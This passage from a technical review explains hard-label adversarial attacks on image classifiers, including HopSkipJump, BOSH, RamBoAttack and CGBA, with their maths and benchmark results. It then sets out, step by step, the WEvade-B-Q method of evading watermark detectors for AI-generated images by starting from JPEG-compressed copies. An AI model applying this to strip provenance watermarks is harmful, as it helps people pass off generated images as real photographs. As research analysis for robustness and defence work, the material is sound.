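3. Subtract the mean answer $\bar\phi$ from each answer, and average the vectors with the results as weights:

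$$\widehat{\nabla S} = \frac{1}{B_t - 1}\sum_{b=1}^{B_t} \big(\phi(x_t + \delta_t u_b) - \bar\phi\big)\, u_b.$$

4. Scale this estimate to length 1 and call it $v_t$. Move from $x_t$ along $v_t$ by a step of $\xi_t = \|x_t - x^\star\| / \sqrt{t}$. If the new image doesn't get the wanted decision, halve the step until it does.
5. Go back to the binary search with the new image.

After the last iteration, one more binary search gives the result.

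The move in step 4 doesn't head for the original. It goes deeper into the region of wanted decisions, so the image usually gets farther from the original for a moment, and the binary search then brings it back along a different line. The drawing shows why this helps. The attack has arrived at (3, 4), and a perfect estimate of the direction would be straight to the right:

| Iteration | Point on the boundary | Distance from the original | Step | Point after the step |
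|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | 5 | 5 | (8, 4) |
| 2 | (3, 1.5) | 3.35 | 2.37 | (5.37, 1.5) |
| 3 | (3, 0.84) | 3.11 | 1.80 | (4.80, 0.84) |
| 4 | (3, 0.52) | 3.05 | 1.52 | (4.52, 0.52) |
| 5 | (3, 0.35) | 3.02 | | |

The smallest possible distance is 3. Most of the improvement comes in the first iteration.

Subtracting the mean answer matters because binary search never ends exactly on the boundary. If $x_t$ is slightly inside the wanted region, perhaps 90 of 100 answers are +1 and 10 are −1. The mean is then 0.8, so each +1 gets a weight of 0.2 and each −1 a weight of −1.8. Each rare answer therefore counts nine times as much as a common one, which helps because the rare answers give more information about where the boundary is. When the answers divide evenly, the mean is zero and the subtraction changes nothing. Chen and colleagues prove that the subtraction reduces the random error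 of the estimate once the mean's distance from zero is on the order of $1/\sqrt{B}$ or more, which is about 0.1 for a batch of 100.

The distance $\delta_t$ between $x_t$ and the test images is a compromise. If it is too large, the boundary curves within the area the test images cover. If it is too small, the test images all fall on the same side of the boundary, because $x_t$ isn't exactly on it. Chen and colleagues set $\delta_t$ to the distance from the original (measured before the binary search) divided by $d$, and make the binary search fine enough to match. At an ℓ2 distance of 10 on a 224 × 224 colour image, each test image then differs from $x_t$ by less than a ten-thousandth of a grey level per pixel value on average. A service that accepts only ordinary image files, with whole-number pixel values, would round such differences away, so an attacker would need a larger $\delta_t$.

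The ℓ∞ version differs in two ways. In step 4, it moves every pixel value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the estimate for that value. In the binary search, it caps the change to any one pixel value and cuts larger changes down to the cap, instead of shrinking the whole perturbation in proportion. It searches for the smallest cap that still gets the wanted decision.

### The convergence theorem

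Chen and colleagues measure progress by the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient, which they call $r$. In the drawing, $r$ is 0.6 at (3, 4) and would be 1 at (3, 0), where the perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle. Their theorem states that

$$0 \le 1 - r(x_t, x^\star) \le c\, t^{\,q-1}$$

for some constant $c$, if the step is $\|x_t - x^\star\|\, t^{-q}$ with $q$ strictly between ½ and 1. The perturbation therefore turns towards the gradient as the iterations continue.

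The proof assumes two classes. It also requires the margin $S$ to be twice differentiable, with a gradient that does not change too abruptly anywhere within the starting distance of the original and does not vanish on the boundary. A more distant start therefore requires the margin to be smooth over a larger region. Standard networks such as ResNets don't strictly meet these conditions, because their layers are not differentiable everywhere.

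The attack also differs from the theorem in two ways. It uses an estimate of the gradient, although the theorem assumes that the attacker knows the true one, and it sets $q = ½$, just outside the range that the theorem covers. Chen and colleagues chose that value with the theorem as a guide and then tested it on CIFAR-10, where it did better than steps that shrank faster, stayed in proportion to the distance, or had a fixed length.

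Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only a stationary point, where small movements along the boundary do not reduce the distance to the original to first order. A curved boundary can have many such points, at different distances from the original.

### Why an iteration can increase the distance

In the drawing the estimate was perfect. Suppose instead that it points 30° too far upwards. In the first iteration, the step leads from (3, 4) to (7.33, 6.5), and the binary search returns to (3, 2.66). The distance is now 4.01, down from 5, but the reduction is smaller than with the perfect estimate. In the third iteration, the same error leads from (3, 0.84) to (4.56, 1.74), and the binary search returns to (3, 1.14), which increases the distance from 3.11 to 3.21.

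The same error does harm later because the perturbation itself has become better aligned with the gradient. Let $D$ be the current distance, $m$ the distance to the nearest point of a flat boundary, and $r = m/D$ as above. If the estimate $v$ has a cosine of $c$ with the true direction, a step of $\xi$ followed by a return to the boundary gives a new distance of

$$D' = \frac{m\,\|(x_t - x^\star) + \xi v\|}{m + \xi c} \le \frac{m\,(D + \xi)}{m + \xi c}.$$

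The right-hand side is at most $D$ whenever $c \ge r$. So on a flat boundary, an iteration can increase the distance only if the estimated direction is less aligned with the gradient than the current perturbation is.

On images, the estimates are poorly aligned with the true gradient. With $B$ random vectors and $d$ pixel values, where $d$ is much larger than $B$, the expected cosine is about $\sqrt{2B/(\pi d)}$. For the first batch of 100 on a 224 × 224 colour image this is 0.02, an angle of almost 89°, and a batch of 650 raises it only to 0.05. This is good enough early in an attack, since a perturbation of random noise is hardly aligned with the gradient either. If the boundary were flat and 0.84 away, a perturbation of length 37 would also have a cosine of 0.02. As the perturbation improves, it becomes better aligned with the gradient than the estimates are, and a step can then make it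 larger. The growing batches make such increases less frequent, and the shrinking steps make them smaller.

Curvature can increase the distance even when the direction is exact, because the line back to the original may cross the boundary where the boundary has bent outwards. The proof of the theorem allows for this, since its upper bound on the ratio of each squared distance to the previous one can exceed 1. The bound contains a positive term that grows with the square of the relative step.

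HopSkipJump has no safeguard against such steps. It checks that the new image gets the wanted decision, but not that it is closer to the original, and it returns the image from the last iteration. The Boundary Attack would have rejected the bad step. An attacker using HopSkipJump can get the same protection by saving the closest adversarial image found so far, which requires no extra queries. Chen and colleagues tested a variant that tries several step sizes and keeps the one that ends closest to the original. It used more queries at first and eventually converged at a similar rate.

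### How well HopSkipJump performed

Chen and colleagues compared the attacks on four sets of images, with up to 25,000 queries per image. On ImageNet they used 100 correctly classified images from 10 random classes and a 50-layer ResNet. All attacks began from the same kind of starting point. The median ℓ2 sizes were:

| Goal | Queries | Boundary Attack | Opt | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
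| Untargeted | 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| Untargeted | 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
| Untargeted | 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |
| Targeted | 1,000 | 87.49 | 84.38 | 71.99 |
| Targeted | 5,000 | 82.91 | 71.83 | 38.79 |
| Targeted | 20,000 | 40.92 | 53.78 | 10.95 |

At this image size, 9.75, 2.30 and 0.84 correspond to typical changes of 6.4, 1.5 and 0.6 grey levels per pixel value. The first 1,000 queries allow only about five iterations. In the untargeted ℓ∞ tests, HopSkipJump's median fell from 0.057 to 0.017 to 0.007 at the same three query limits, or from about 15 grey levels to 2. The Boundary Attack, designed for ℓ2, reached 0.030 at 20,000 queries.

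HopSkipJump had still not converged on ImageNet after 25,000 queries, so even 0.84 depends on the query budget as well as the classifier. Chen and colleagues write that the untargeted attack matches white-box attacks after 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but the white-box ℓ2 size they give, 0.96, is for targeted attacks, which are harder. Targeted HopSkipJump's perturbations were more than ten times that size at 20,000 queries.

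The lead over the Boundary Attack is large at every budget, but the numbers for the older attacks differ greatly from paper to paper. Chen and colleagues report a median of 2.71 for the Boundary Attack at 20,000 queries. *Sign-OPT* reports that only 41.6% of images had a perturbation below 3.0 even after 160,000 queries, so its median must have been above 3.0. Both teams attacked a 50-layer ResNet and used 100 images. The ranking of the two older attacks also differs. Chen and colleagues have the Boundary Attack well ahead of Opt at 20,000 queries, while Cheng and colleagues have Opt ahead at about 125,000. The choice of images, the starting points or the scaling of pixel values could explain this. Until someone repeats the tests under the same conditions, only comparisons within one paper are reliable.

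*Sign-OPT* compared its attack directly with HopSkipJump on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that the two needed a similar number of queries. HopSkipJump was slightly faster at first, and Sign-OPT sometimes ended with a smaller perturbation. Sign-OPT's own developers ran this comparison, and they had no reason to understate its lead.

Chen and colleagues also attacked three defended classifiers on MNIST, and counted an attack as successful if the ℓ∞ size was at most 0.3:

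- Against defensive distillation, HopSkipJump succeeded on 86% of images with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000.
- Against a classifier that takes a majority vote over random points around the input, it succeeded on 82% with 2,000 queries. The randomness blurs the boundary, much as in the randomized watermark detectors, and the binary search became unstable until Chen and colleagues made it coarser.
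- Against a network trained on adversarial examples, it succeeded on only 11% with 50,000 queries. A white-box attack managed 7.4%, so this network really was harder to fool at that size.

HopSkipJump doesn't seem to depend on smoothness in practice. Chen and colleagues reduced the digits to black and white and classified them with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that has no gradient. With the more robust of two settings, HopSkipJump's median ℓ2 perturbation size fell to 3 after 3,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack's was still 5 after 25,000.

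### Default starting points

For untargeted attacks, Chen and colleagues start from the original image blended with little more noise than it takes to change the decision, and some of the original remains visible. Brendel and colleagues describe a start from pure noise, which is generally much farther from the original. For targeted attacks, Chen and colleagues start from a random test image of the target class, which may have nothing in common with the original.

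Their paper's introduction of the algorithm swaps these two starting points, with an image from the target class for untargeted attacks and blended noise for targeted ones. This is almost certainly a mistake, because blended noise has little chance of landing in one particular class out of 1,000, and an untargeted attack has no target class to draw from. The paper's description of its experiments has them in the order that makes sense. In their survey, Mahmood and colleagues also describe HopSkipJump as starting from the original image with added noise.

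The difference between the two starts may explain part of the gap between 0.84 and 10.95 at 20,000 queries. Chen and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. A targeted attack has to reach one particular class, and because it starts from an arbitrary image, it may get trapped in a bad local minimum, much farther from the original than the nearest point on the boundary. They did not test other starting images and left the search for better ones to future work.

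## 2019 to 2023: evidence that the starting point affects the final perturbation

Between 2019 and 2023, several groups looked for better starting points. Their experiments bear on two claims. The first is that an attack from a better starting point has a smaller perturbation than one from a worse starting point after the same number of queries, such as 1,000. The second is that its perturbation is still smaller after both attacks have run until they stop improving. Few people would doubt the first claim. The second matters more for judging a classifier, because if it is true, even a very long run from one starting point can overestimate how much an attacker has to change the image.

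### The flat-boundary calculation

Suppose the boundary is flat and its nearest point is at distance $m$ from the original. The shortest path meets the boundary at a right angle. If the starting point lies in a direction at an angle $\theta$ from that path, the first binary search ends at a distance of

$$D(\theta) = \frac{m}{\cos\theta}.$$

At 60° this is twice the shortest distance, and at 80° it is almost six times. At 90° or more the line never reaches the boundary.

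In an image with thousands of pixel values, almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the shortest path to the decision boundary. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the cosine is typically about 1/55, and a random direction that reaches the boundary does so at about 55 times the shortest distance. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the factor is about 390.

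Trying more random directions reduces the factor of 55, but slowly. With 100 directions, the largest cosine averages about $2.5/\sqrt{d}$, which lowers the factor to 22, and even with 10,000 directions it is still 14.

The search removes this disadvantage much faster. In HopSkipJump's first iteration, 100 test images give an estimate of the gradient direction whose expected cosine with the true gradient is 0.14 at this image size. The flat-boundary formula for $D'$ in the previous section then puts an attack that began at $55m$ at about $8.7m$, and one that began at $22m$ at about $7.5m$. The first attack began 2.5 times as far away as the second and is now 17% farther away. Later iterations close the rest of the gap. Comparing 100 directions also takes at least 100 queries, and on a flat boundary the attacker would do better to use them for the gradient estimate.

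### Boundaries with more than one low point

If we add a second wanted region to the earlier drawing, to the left of x = −2, an attack that starts from (6, 8) still converges to (3, 0), at a distance of 3. An attack that starts from (−6, 8) converges to (−2, 0), at a distance of 2. More queries don't help the first attacker, who learns nothing about the left-hand region from test images near x = 3.

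The same thing can happen with a single connected boundary. Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2021), in *RamBoAttack*, drew one in two dimensions,

$$z_2 = (z_1 - 2)(z_1 - 1)^2(z_1 + 1)^3,$$

with the wanted decision above the curve. They ran three attacks 100,000 times each from one starting point, with different random numbers every time. The Boundary Attack and Sign-OPT never found the point on the curve nearest the original, and HopSkipJump found it in 2.5% of runs. From other starting points, all three attacks could find it.

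The 2.5% matters for interpreting the experiments that follow, because two runs from the same starting point can end in different places by chance. When runs from different starting points end differently, the starting point may be only part of the reason.

### Four hundred starts on one digit

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *BOSH*, tested whether the starting direction still affects the perturbation size after the attack converges. They ran Sign-OPT to convergence on one MNIST digit from about 400 random starting directions. Against a neural network, the final ℓ2 sizes ranged from 1.36 to 1.55, so the largest was 14% above the smallest. The white-box Carlini–Wagner attack ended between 1.41 and 1.47. Against an ensemble of gradient-boosted decision trees, Sign-OPT's results ranged from 0.5 to 1.5.

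This evidence comes from a single digit, and Sign-OPT's own random draws may account for some of the spread. For neural networks, a 14% range is arguably small, which fits with Brendel and colleagues' ten runs on one image, but a threefold range is not small.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that hard-label attacks depend more on the start because they only ever move along the boundary, whereas a white-box attack can also move on either side of it. Their remedy, BOSH, is a procedure that they wrap around an existing attack:

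1. Draw a pool of random starting directions, 30 in most tests, and run the attack for a set number of iterations on each.
2. Discard the directions with the largest perturbations, normally the worst half.
3. Replace them with new directions. To choose these, sort every direction recorded so far into the best 20% and the rest, and estimate how densely each group fills the space. Draw 100 candidates from around the best group and keep the one that is most typical of that group compared with the rest.
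4. Run all the directions again, for longer this time, and repeat.

Step 3 is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which uses past results to decide where to look next. (The paper's main text has the attacker keep the candidate with the lowest ratio of the two densities, but its own proof calls for the highest.)

On 100 MNIST digits and a neural network, with Sign-OPT as the underlying attack, the results were:

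| Method | Starts | Average ℓ2 size | Total queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 1 | 1.07 | 25,456 |
| Sign-OPT, best of all runs | 30 | 0.98 | 771,283 |
| Sign-OPT, best of all runs | 100 | 0.91 | 2,567,382 |
| Discarding only, no new directions | 30 | 0.99 | 161,183 |
| BOSH | 30 | 0.91 | 252,014 |
| BOSH | 100 | 0.87 | 829,865 |

Running the attack from a hundred starting points reduced the average perturbation by 15% but used a hundred times as many queries as a single run. BOSH achieved the same reduction with ten times as many (252,014 rather than 25,456). Neither comparison gave the single run an equal number of queries. The 15% is due to the starting points if the single run had converged after 25,456 queries, but if its perturbation was still shrinking, some of the 15% is due to the larger query budget.

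Two rows of the table have similar query totals. BOSH with 100 starts used 8% more queries than 30 independent plain runs, and its perturbations were 11% smaller. So an attacker who has already decided to use several hundred thousand queries per image would do better with BOSH than with independent runs.

In the discarding-only row, dropping half the directions at each stage used about a fifth of the queries of 30 full runs, and the result was almost as good (0.99 against 0.98). The directions that led early on must usually have been among the best at the end too, or the procedure would have discarded the ones that would have finished best. With BOSH, though, the best final direction usually came from the replacements rather than the original pool.

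The average perturbation fell from 0.14 to 0.10 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.43 to 1.18 on ImageNet, but Xiao and colleagues give no query totals for these comparisons. When they applied BOSH to the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST, the average fell from 0.96 to 0.91. BOSH reached the same average using only the model's decisions, so on MNIST full access to the model no longer gave the attacker a smaller perturbation, though it still made the perturbation easier to find.

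### Tree ensembles

Each decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so an ensemble's decision boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at right angles. An attack that accepts only small improvements can get stuck at any of these corners. Xiao and colleagues applied the same method to the older Opt attack on tree ensembles, and the gains were larger than for neural networks. The average perturbation fell by 24% on MNIST and by 39% on HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset. They again give no query totals.

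An exact solver can compute the smallest possible perturbation for many tree ensembles. Pigmans (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Attacks on Decision Tree Ensembles*, compared the results of the Leaf Tuple attack with this exact minimum on nine datasets, whereas every other study in this section can only compare one attack's result with another's. Leaf Tuple isn't a hard-label attack, because it reads the trees' thresholds, but it also searches locally from random starting points.

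Increasing the number of starts per input from 2 to 100 (or to 50 on the three slowest datasets) reduced the average perturbation on every dataset. The average was still falling at the largest number of starts in every case except the simplest, an ensemble of four trees for breast cancer data, where the attack had reached the exact minimum. Pigmans then ran 1,000 starts on each of the first 100 test inputs. In the breast cancer data, no input needed more than 50 starts on average to reach the minimum. For most of the MNIST digits, none of the 1,000 starts reached it. On one digit, the perturbations from the best and worst starts differed by about 0.8 in ℓ∞ size, where the largest possible change is 1.

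But every dataset had some inputs for which all 1,000 starts reached the minimum. One start is enough for these inputs, but an attacker cannot recognise them in advance.

Pigmans also tried to improve the random starting points by drawing them from a narrower region around the original. On the breast cancer data, this made the average perturbation slightly larger for the inputs where every setting succeeded. The overall average still fell by about 15%, because the attack found no starting point for about 10% of the inputs. Those inputs need the largest perturbations, so leaving them out lowered the average. The same error can affect any comparison of hard-label attacks that averages only over successes.

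Another setting improved results on the first 100 test inputs of the ijcnn dataset but did worse than the default on the next 100.

### Targeted attacks and hard cases

The large effects reported for image classifiers come from targeted attacks. Vo and colleagues attacked each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images towards each of the nine other classes, allowing 50,000 queries for each of the 90,000 pairs of an original image and a target class. They call a pair a hard case for a given attack if the final ℓ2 size stays above a threshold, usually 0.9. The Boundary Attack, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump all had hard cases, which were more common for some combinations of classes than for others. In one hard case, with a car as the original image and dog as the target class, the perturbation did not get smaller even with 100,000 queries.

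One study took 100 of each attack's hard cases and ran the attack on each from 10 random starting images, with 50,000 queries per run. The final perturbation sizes varied widely between starts. For one image of a car, the Boundary Attack did better from one picture of a dog, while Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump did better from another. An attacker therefore can't rank starting images once and use the ranking for every attack.

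Vo and colleagues selected the hard cases because they had gone badly, so these cases exaggerate the typical effect. On 100 pairs that were not hard, the attacks performed about equally well. A balanced sample, with equal numbers of images from each class, better represents ordinary cases, and the older attacks' results also varied considerably with the starting point in that sample.

The attack that gives *RamBoAttack* its name is an attempt to escape from bad local minima. It runs HopSkipJump or Sign-OPT until progress stalls, then switches to changing small square blocks of the image. It moves the pixel values in a randomly chosen block towards the original, submits the result, and keeps the change if the classifier still returns the target class. A large change to a few pixels can take the image across a gap that small changes to all the pixels would not. After that, Sign-OPT refines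 the result. On the balanced samples, the ℓ2 sizes for targeted attacks were:

| Images | Attack | Mean, 25,000 queries | Median, 25,000 | Mean, 50,000 | Median, 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump | 0.507 | 0.296 | 0.460 | 0.273 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sign-OPT | 0.526 | 0.286 | 0.420 | 0.267 |
| CIFAR-10 | RamBoAttack (from HopSkipJump) | 0.336 | 0.283 | 0.300 | 0.260 |
| ImageNet | HopSkipJump | 11.91 | 10.87 | 7.09 | 4.87 |
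| ImageNet | Sign-OPT | 14.21 | 9.81 | 7.79 | 5.87 |
| ImageNet | RamBoAttack (from HopSkipJump) | 11.33 | 8.62 | 4.80 | 3.92 |

These comparisons give each attack the same total number of queries. On CIFAR-10, the medians at 50,000 queries are within 5% of each other, but HopSkipJump's mean is 50% larger than RamBoAttack's, so a minority of very large perturbations must be raising it. Doubling HopSkipJump's budget lowered its mean by only 9%. Most of the runs in that minority were therefore probably stuck rather than slow, and the gap in means seems likely to remain with more queries. On ImageNet, the same doubling more than halved HopSkipJump's median, so many runs were still improving, and a larger budget may close part of the gap at 50,000 queries.

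*Sign-OPT* recommends the median as the most suitable measure because a hard-label attack always has a valid adversarial example to return, whenever it stops. Vo and colleagues object that the median hides the hard cases, and the CIFAR-10 rows support their objection. The median is fine for measuring how far a typical attacker gets, but not for judging whether the classifier resists small perturbations on particular images, because a stuck attack makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

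In untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, RamBoAttack performed about as well as Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump. Its advantage was largest in targeted attacks.

### Boundary curvature and the choice of a target image

The difference between targeted and untargeted attacks may come from the shape of the boundary. In *CGBA*, Reza, Rahmati and colleagues traced the boundary through a two-dimensional slice for each of five untargeted and five targeted attacks. It was nearly flat in the untargeted slices but curved strongly around a narrow region of the target class in the targeted ones. Ten slices is a small sample, but the pattern fits both the flat-boundary calculation, in which the starting point soon stops affecting the perturbation, and the hard cases, in which its effect lasts longer.

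The CGBA attack replaces HopSkipJump's step and straight-line search with a search along a semicircle. The semicircle runs from the current boundary point to the original and bends towards the estimated gradient direction. In the drawing with a single boundary at x = 3, the attack is at (3, 4), and the semicircle has its centre at (1.5, 2) and a radius of 2.5. It crosses the boundary again at (3, 0), so one search finds the nearest point, which HopSkipJump was still approaching after four iterations. The crossing is the nearest point because any angle inscribed in a semicircle is a right angle, so the line from the original to the crossing is perpendicular to the boundary. On an image, the attack finds only the best point in one slice, which depends on a noisy gradient estimate. Still, every other point on the semicircle is closer to the original than the current one, so the perturbation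 can't grow.

When the region that gives the wanted decision is narrow, the far part of the semicircle can lead to a poor boundary crossing. For targeted attacks, Reza and colleagues therefore use a variant, CGBA-H, which tries smaller and smaller turns away from the current point until one gets the wanted decision, then searches along the straight line to the original. They tested the attacks on a ResNet-50 with 1,000 pairs of ImageNet images, starting every attack from the same random target images. After 20,000 queries, the median ℓ2 size of the perturbation was 7.99 for HopSkipJump, 5.38 for CGBA and 4.03 for CGBA-H. Budgets and starts were equal, so the difference comes from the search. Part of HopSkipJump's larger perturbation may come from how the attacks draw their random test images, since only CGBA and CGBA-H use a reduced set of frequencies.

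Reza and colleagues then tried up to $K = 50$ images of the target class, rather than one random image, and started from the image whose boundary point was nearest the original. With one image, the first perturbation had an ℓ2 size of about 85 and took about 20 queries to find. With 50, it was smaller by more than 30 and took about 110 more queries.

That is little more than two queries per additional image, far fewer than a binary search takes. A single query at the best distance found so far, as in Sign-OPT, is enough to reject most images. If the images are tried in random order, three or four of the 49 additional ones should improve on that distance and need a binary search. With one query for each of the 49 images and about 20 for each search, the total is roughly 120, close to the reported figure.

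Trying many starting images is an efficient use of queries in a targeted attack. The best of 50 images gives a first perturbation of about 55 after about 130 queries, while CGBA-H, starting from one random image, had a median of 56 on ResNet-50 after 1,000 queries. This differs from the flat-boundary calculation, in which early queries were better used on the gradient estimate, because a good estimate helps less when the target class occupies a narrow region, and because target-class images are very different from random directions.

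Both CGBA and CGBA-H converged faster from the better start, even counting the additional queries. This is fair evidence that the starting point affects the perturbation size at a fixed query budget. It doesn't establish an effect on the perturbation size at convergence, because a search that reaches the same size sooner also converges faster.

### Patches and known perturbations

Thomas Brunner and colleagues proposed in *Copy and Paste* (2019) to start from the original image with parts of a target-class image pasted in, rather than from a whole target-class image. If the two images differ about equally everywhere, a patch that covers a quarter of the picture gives a starting perturbation with half the ℓ2 size of a full replacement, because ℓ2 size grows with the square root of the number of changed values. However, the attacker needs queries to find a patch that produces the target class.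 Later attacks start from a compressed copy of the original or build a starting direction from the image's frequencies.

An attacker who has already attacked other images can also reuse the results. Mathur's *Initializing Hard-Label Black-Box Adversarial Attacks Using Known Perturbations* changed only the first stage of Sign-OPT. The attack measures the distance to the boundary along perturbations that worked on other images, instead of in random directions. This made the initial perturbation significantly smaller on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

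The flat-boundary formula suggests why. If a known perturbation has a cosine of just 0.2 with the new image's shortest path to the boundary, the first boundary point is 5 times farther than the nearest one instead of 55 times. Sign-OPT already tests 100 random directions before it starts, so testing 100 known ones instead should take about as many queries, not counting those used to find them. Those earlier queries hardly matter to someone attacking thousands of images, but they are nearly all of the total for someone attacking only one.

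However, Pigmans found that a smaller initial perturbation brought much less benefit in the final results. He started attacks on tree ensembles from points that had worked well on nearby inputs. The attack did worse than with random starts when the collection of such points was small, and the same or slightly better when it was larger.

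## 2023: JPEG-compressed starting images against AI-image watermarks

Jiang, Zhang and Gong (2023), in *Evading Watermark based Detection of AI-Generated Content*, attacked watermarks that mark an image as AI-generated, using JPEG-compressed copies of the image as starting points for HopSkipJump. Compression often gives an attacker a starting point against a watermark detector, because the watermark is much fainter than the picture and compression can destroy it while leaving the picture recognisable. Compression rarely provides a starting point against an ordinary image classifier, because a compressed photograph of a cat is usually still classified as a cat.

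Companies had begun to use such watermarks by then. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E put a visible mark in the bottom right corner of its images, and Stable Diffusion, a generator with public code, embedded an invisible one. Someone who removes the mark can pass the image off as a real photograph or claim to have made it themselves.

Jiang and colleagues call their attacks WEvade. There are four variants, which differ in what the attacker has:

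| Variant | What the attacker has | Method |
|---|---|---|
| WEvade-W-I | The decoder | Flip every bit of the watermark |
| WEvade-W-II | The decoder | Overwrite the watermark with random bits |
| WEvade-B-S | A surrogate decoder | Run WEvade-W-II on the surrogate |
| WEvade-B-Q | Yes-or-no answers from the detector | Run HopSkipJump from a compressed copy |

WEvade-B-Q is the hard-label attack. The attacker could get the yes-or-no answers it needs from a provider's detection website, from an app or browser plug-in, or from a social network that blocks images it recognises as AI-generated. Using a social network could be slow because the attacker has to upload each altered copy and wait to see whether it stays up.

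### Bitwise accuracy and the threshold

These watermarks are strings of bits. An encoder takes an image and the string, and returns a nearly identical image that carries the string. A decoder takes any image and returns a string of the same length, even if the image has no watermark. In the newer methods, the encoder and decoder are neural networks trained together.

Bitwise accuracy is the share of decoded bits that match the true watermark. If the true watermark is 10110010 and the decoder returns 10100011, six of the eight bits match and the bitwise accuracy is 0.75. A watermarked image normally scores close to 1. An unmarked image scores about 0.5, because its decoded bits match the watermark only by chance.

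The standard detector, which Jiang and colleagues call single-tail, flags an image as AI-generated if its bitwise accuracy is above a threshold $\tau$. An attacker with access to the decoder can defeat it by changing the image so that every decoded bit is flipped, which lowers the accuracy to 0. But an accuracy of 0 is as suspicious as an accuracy of 1, since an unmarked image would fail to match any of 30 bits only about once in a billion times. Jiang and colleagues therefore proposed a double-tail detector, which also flags an image if its accuracy is below $1-\tau$. It catches every image altered by WEvade-W-I, while the single-tail detector misses all of them.

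### The false-positive rate

The provider wants the detector to flag very few unmarked images. If it draws the watermark at random, each decoded bit of an unmarked image has an even chance of matching, as in a coin toss. For a 30-bit watermark and a detector that flags at least 26 matches or at most 4, the false-positive rate is

$$2\sum_{k=26}^{30}\binom{30}{k}\frac{1}{2^{30}} = \frac{2 \times 31{,}931}{1{,}073{,}741{,}824} \approx 0.00006,$$

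or about 6 in 100,000. The factor of 2 is for the lower tail, and a single-tail detector would have half this rate.

Jiang and colleagues aim for a rate below 1 in 10,000 and give the threshold for 30 bits as 0.83. A threshold of exactly 0.83 would also flag images with 25 matches, since 25/30 is 0.833, and the rate would rise to about 3.2 in 10,000. The 0.83 is probably 25/30 rounded down. *A Transfer Attack to Image Watermarks* (2024) gives it as "$\tau \approx 0.83$".

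A longer watermark can have a lower threshold, because the fraction of bits that match by chance tends to be closer to half when there are more bits. With 256 bits, the double-tail detector needs a threshold of only about 0.621 to meet the same limit on false positives.

The coin-toss calculation is an average over all the watermarks the provider might have drawn. If a badly trained decoder returned the same 30 bits for every unmarked image, the provider would have about a 6 in 100,000 chance of drawing a watermark for which the detector flags all of them, and would otherwise have no false positives. Real decoders are much less extreme, but Jiang and colleagues note that theirs may return correlated watermarks for different images. Their measured false-positive rates were close to the theoretical ones, although they used only 100 images for each measurement, which is far too few to check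 a rate of 1 in 10,000.

### Compressing the image to find a start

WEvade-B-Q changes how HopSkipJump begins and when it ends:

1. Compress the watermarked image as a JPEG at quality 99 and submit it to the detector. If the detector still flags it, try quality 90, then 70, 50, 30, 10 and 1. The first version that the detector misses is the starting point.
2. If the detector flags all seven, use HopSkipJump's usual start, the image blended with noise.
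3. Run HopSkipJump from there, keeping the closest successful image.
4. Stop when the query budget runs out or the perturbation has stopped shrinking for several iterations in a row.

Finding the compressed starting image takes at most seven queries. The list of JPEG qualities is coarse, so if quality 65 would have been enough, the attack starts from quality 50. This hardly matters, because the binary search that follows removes most of the excess perturbation.

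A JPEG-compressed copy is usually a closer starting point than noise because compression preserves the overall picture. JPEG divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, converts each block into frequencies and rounds the results, more coarsely at lower quality. The rounding affects fine detail most and changes smooth areas little. It can also remove a faint watermark by erasing small changes to the frequencies.

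Random noise pulls every pixel towards an arbitrary value and, by the flat-boundary calculation, must be strong before the decision changes. JPEG compression tends to remove the kind of faint detail that carries a watermark, so its perturbation is probably closer in direction to the shortest path to the boundary.

Starting from a JPEG-compressed image works only if compression destroys the watermark, and some watermarks survive it. In *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compressed images carrying a 30-bit watermark from HiDDeN, a neural watermarking method from 2018. Even at quality 20, the detector missed only about 25% of them. They had trained this version to withstand random noise, which may also have helped it survive compression. For the other 75%, WEvade-B-Q would have to use quality 10 or 1, which damage the image much more, or start from noise instead.

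*Robust Watermarks Leak* (2025) reports success rates from 0 to 93% for JPEG compression on one set of photographs. *JIGMARK* (2024) tests a newer watermark against WEvade-B-Q and describes the first stage of the attack as heavy distortion of the image.

### An evasion rate of 100% by construction

WEvade-B-Q always achieves an evasion rate of 100% because it starts from an image that the detector already misses and replaces it only with other images that the detector misses. An attack that only submitted a grey rectangle would also achieve 100%. The evasion rate therefore doesn't measure how good the attack is or how robust the watermark is, and the size of the perturbation is the result that matters.

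The 100% also applies only to the detector that the attacker queried, at the threshold it used at the time. If the search ends just past the boundary of a 30-bit detector, the image has 25 matching bits, and one more would get it flagged. Attacked images from the first BOWS contest were fragile in the same way. An attacker who expects a website to recompress the image would have to move further past the boundary, which would make the perturbation larger than those Jiang and colleagues report.

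### The tests

Jiang and colleagues took 10,000 images from each of COCO, ImageNet and Conceptual Captions to train the watermark encoders and decoders, and another 100 from each for testing. They resized all the images to 128 × 128 pixels. These are standard benchmark datasets rather than collections of AI-generated images, but this probably matters little because the detector checks only for the watermark.

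The tests used two neural watermarks, HiDDeN with 30 bits and UDH with 256 bits. UDH turns the watermark into a QR code, converts that into a faint secret image and adds it to the picture pixel by pixel. Without an attack, both detectors made almost no errors at thresholds from 0.7 to 0.95 for HiDDeN and from 0.6 to 0.99 for UDH.

In most tests they measured the perturbation by its ℓ∞ size. They compared WEvade-B-Q with ordinary image processing, setting each ordinary method just strong enough to get as close as possible to the same evasion rate. On COCO images, with HiDDeN as the watermark, the averages were:

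| Method | Mean ℓ∞ size | In grey levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| WEvade-B-Q, 30 queries | 0.032 | 8 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.109 | 28 |
| JPEG compression | 0.211 | 54 |
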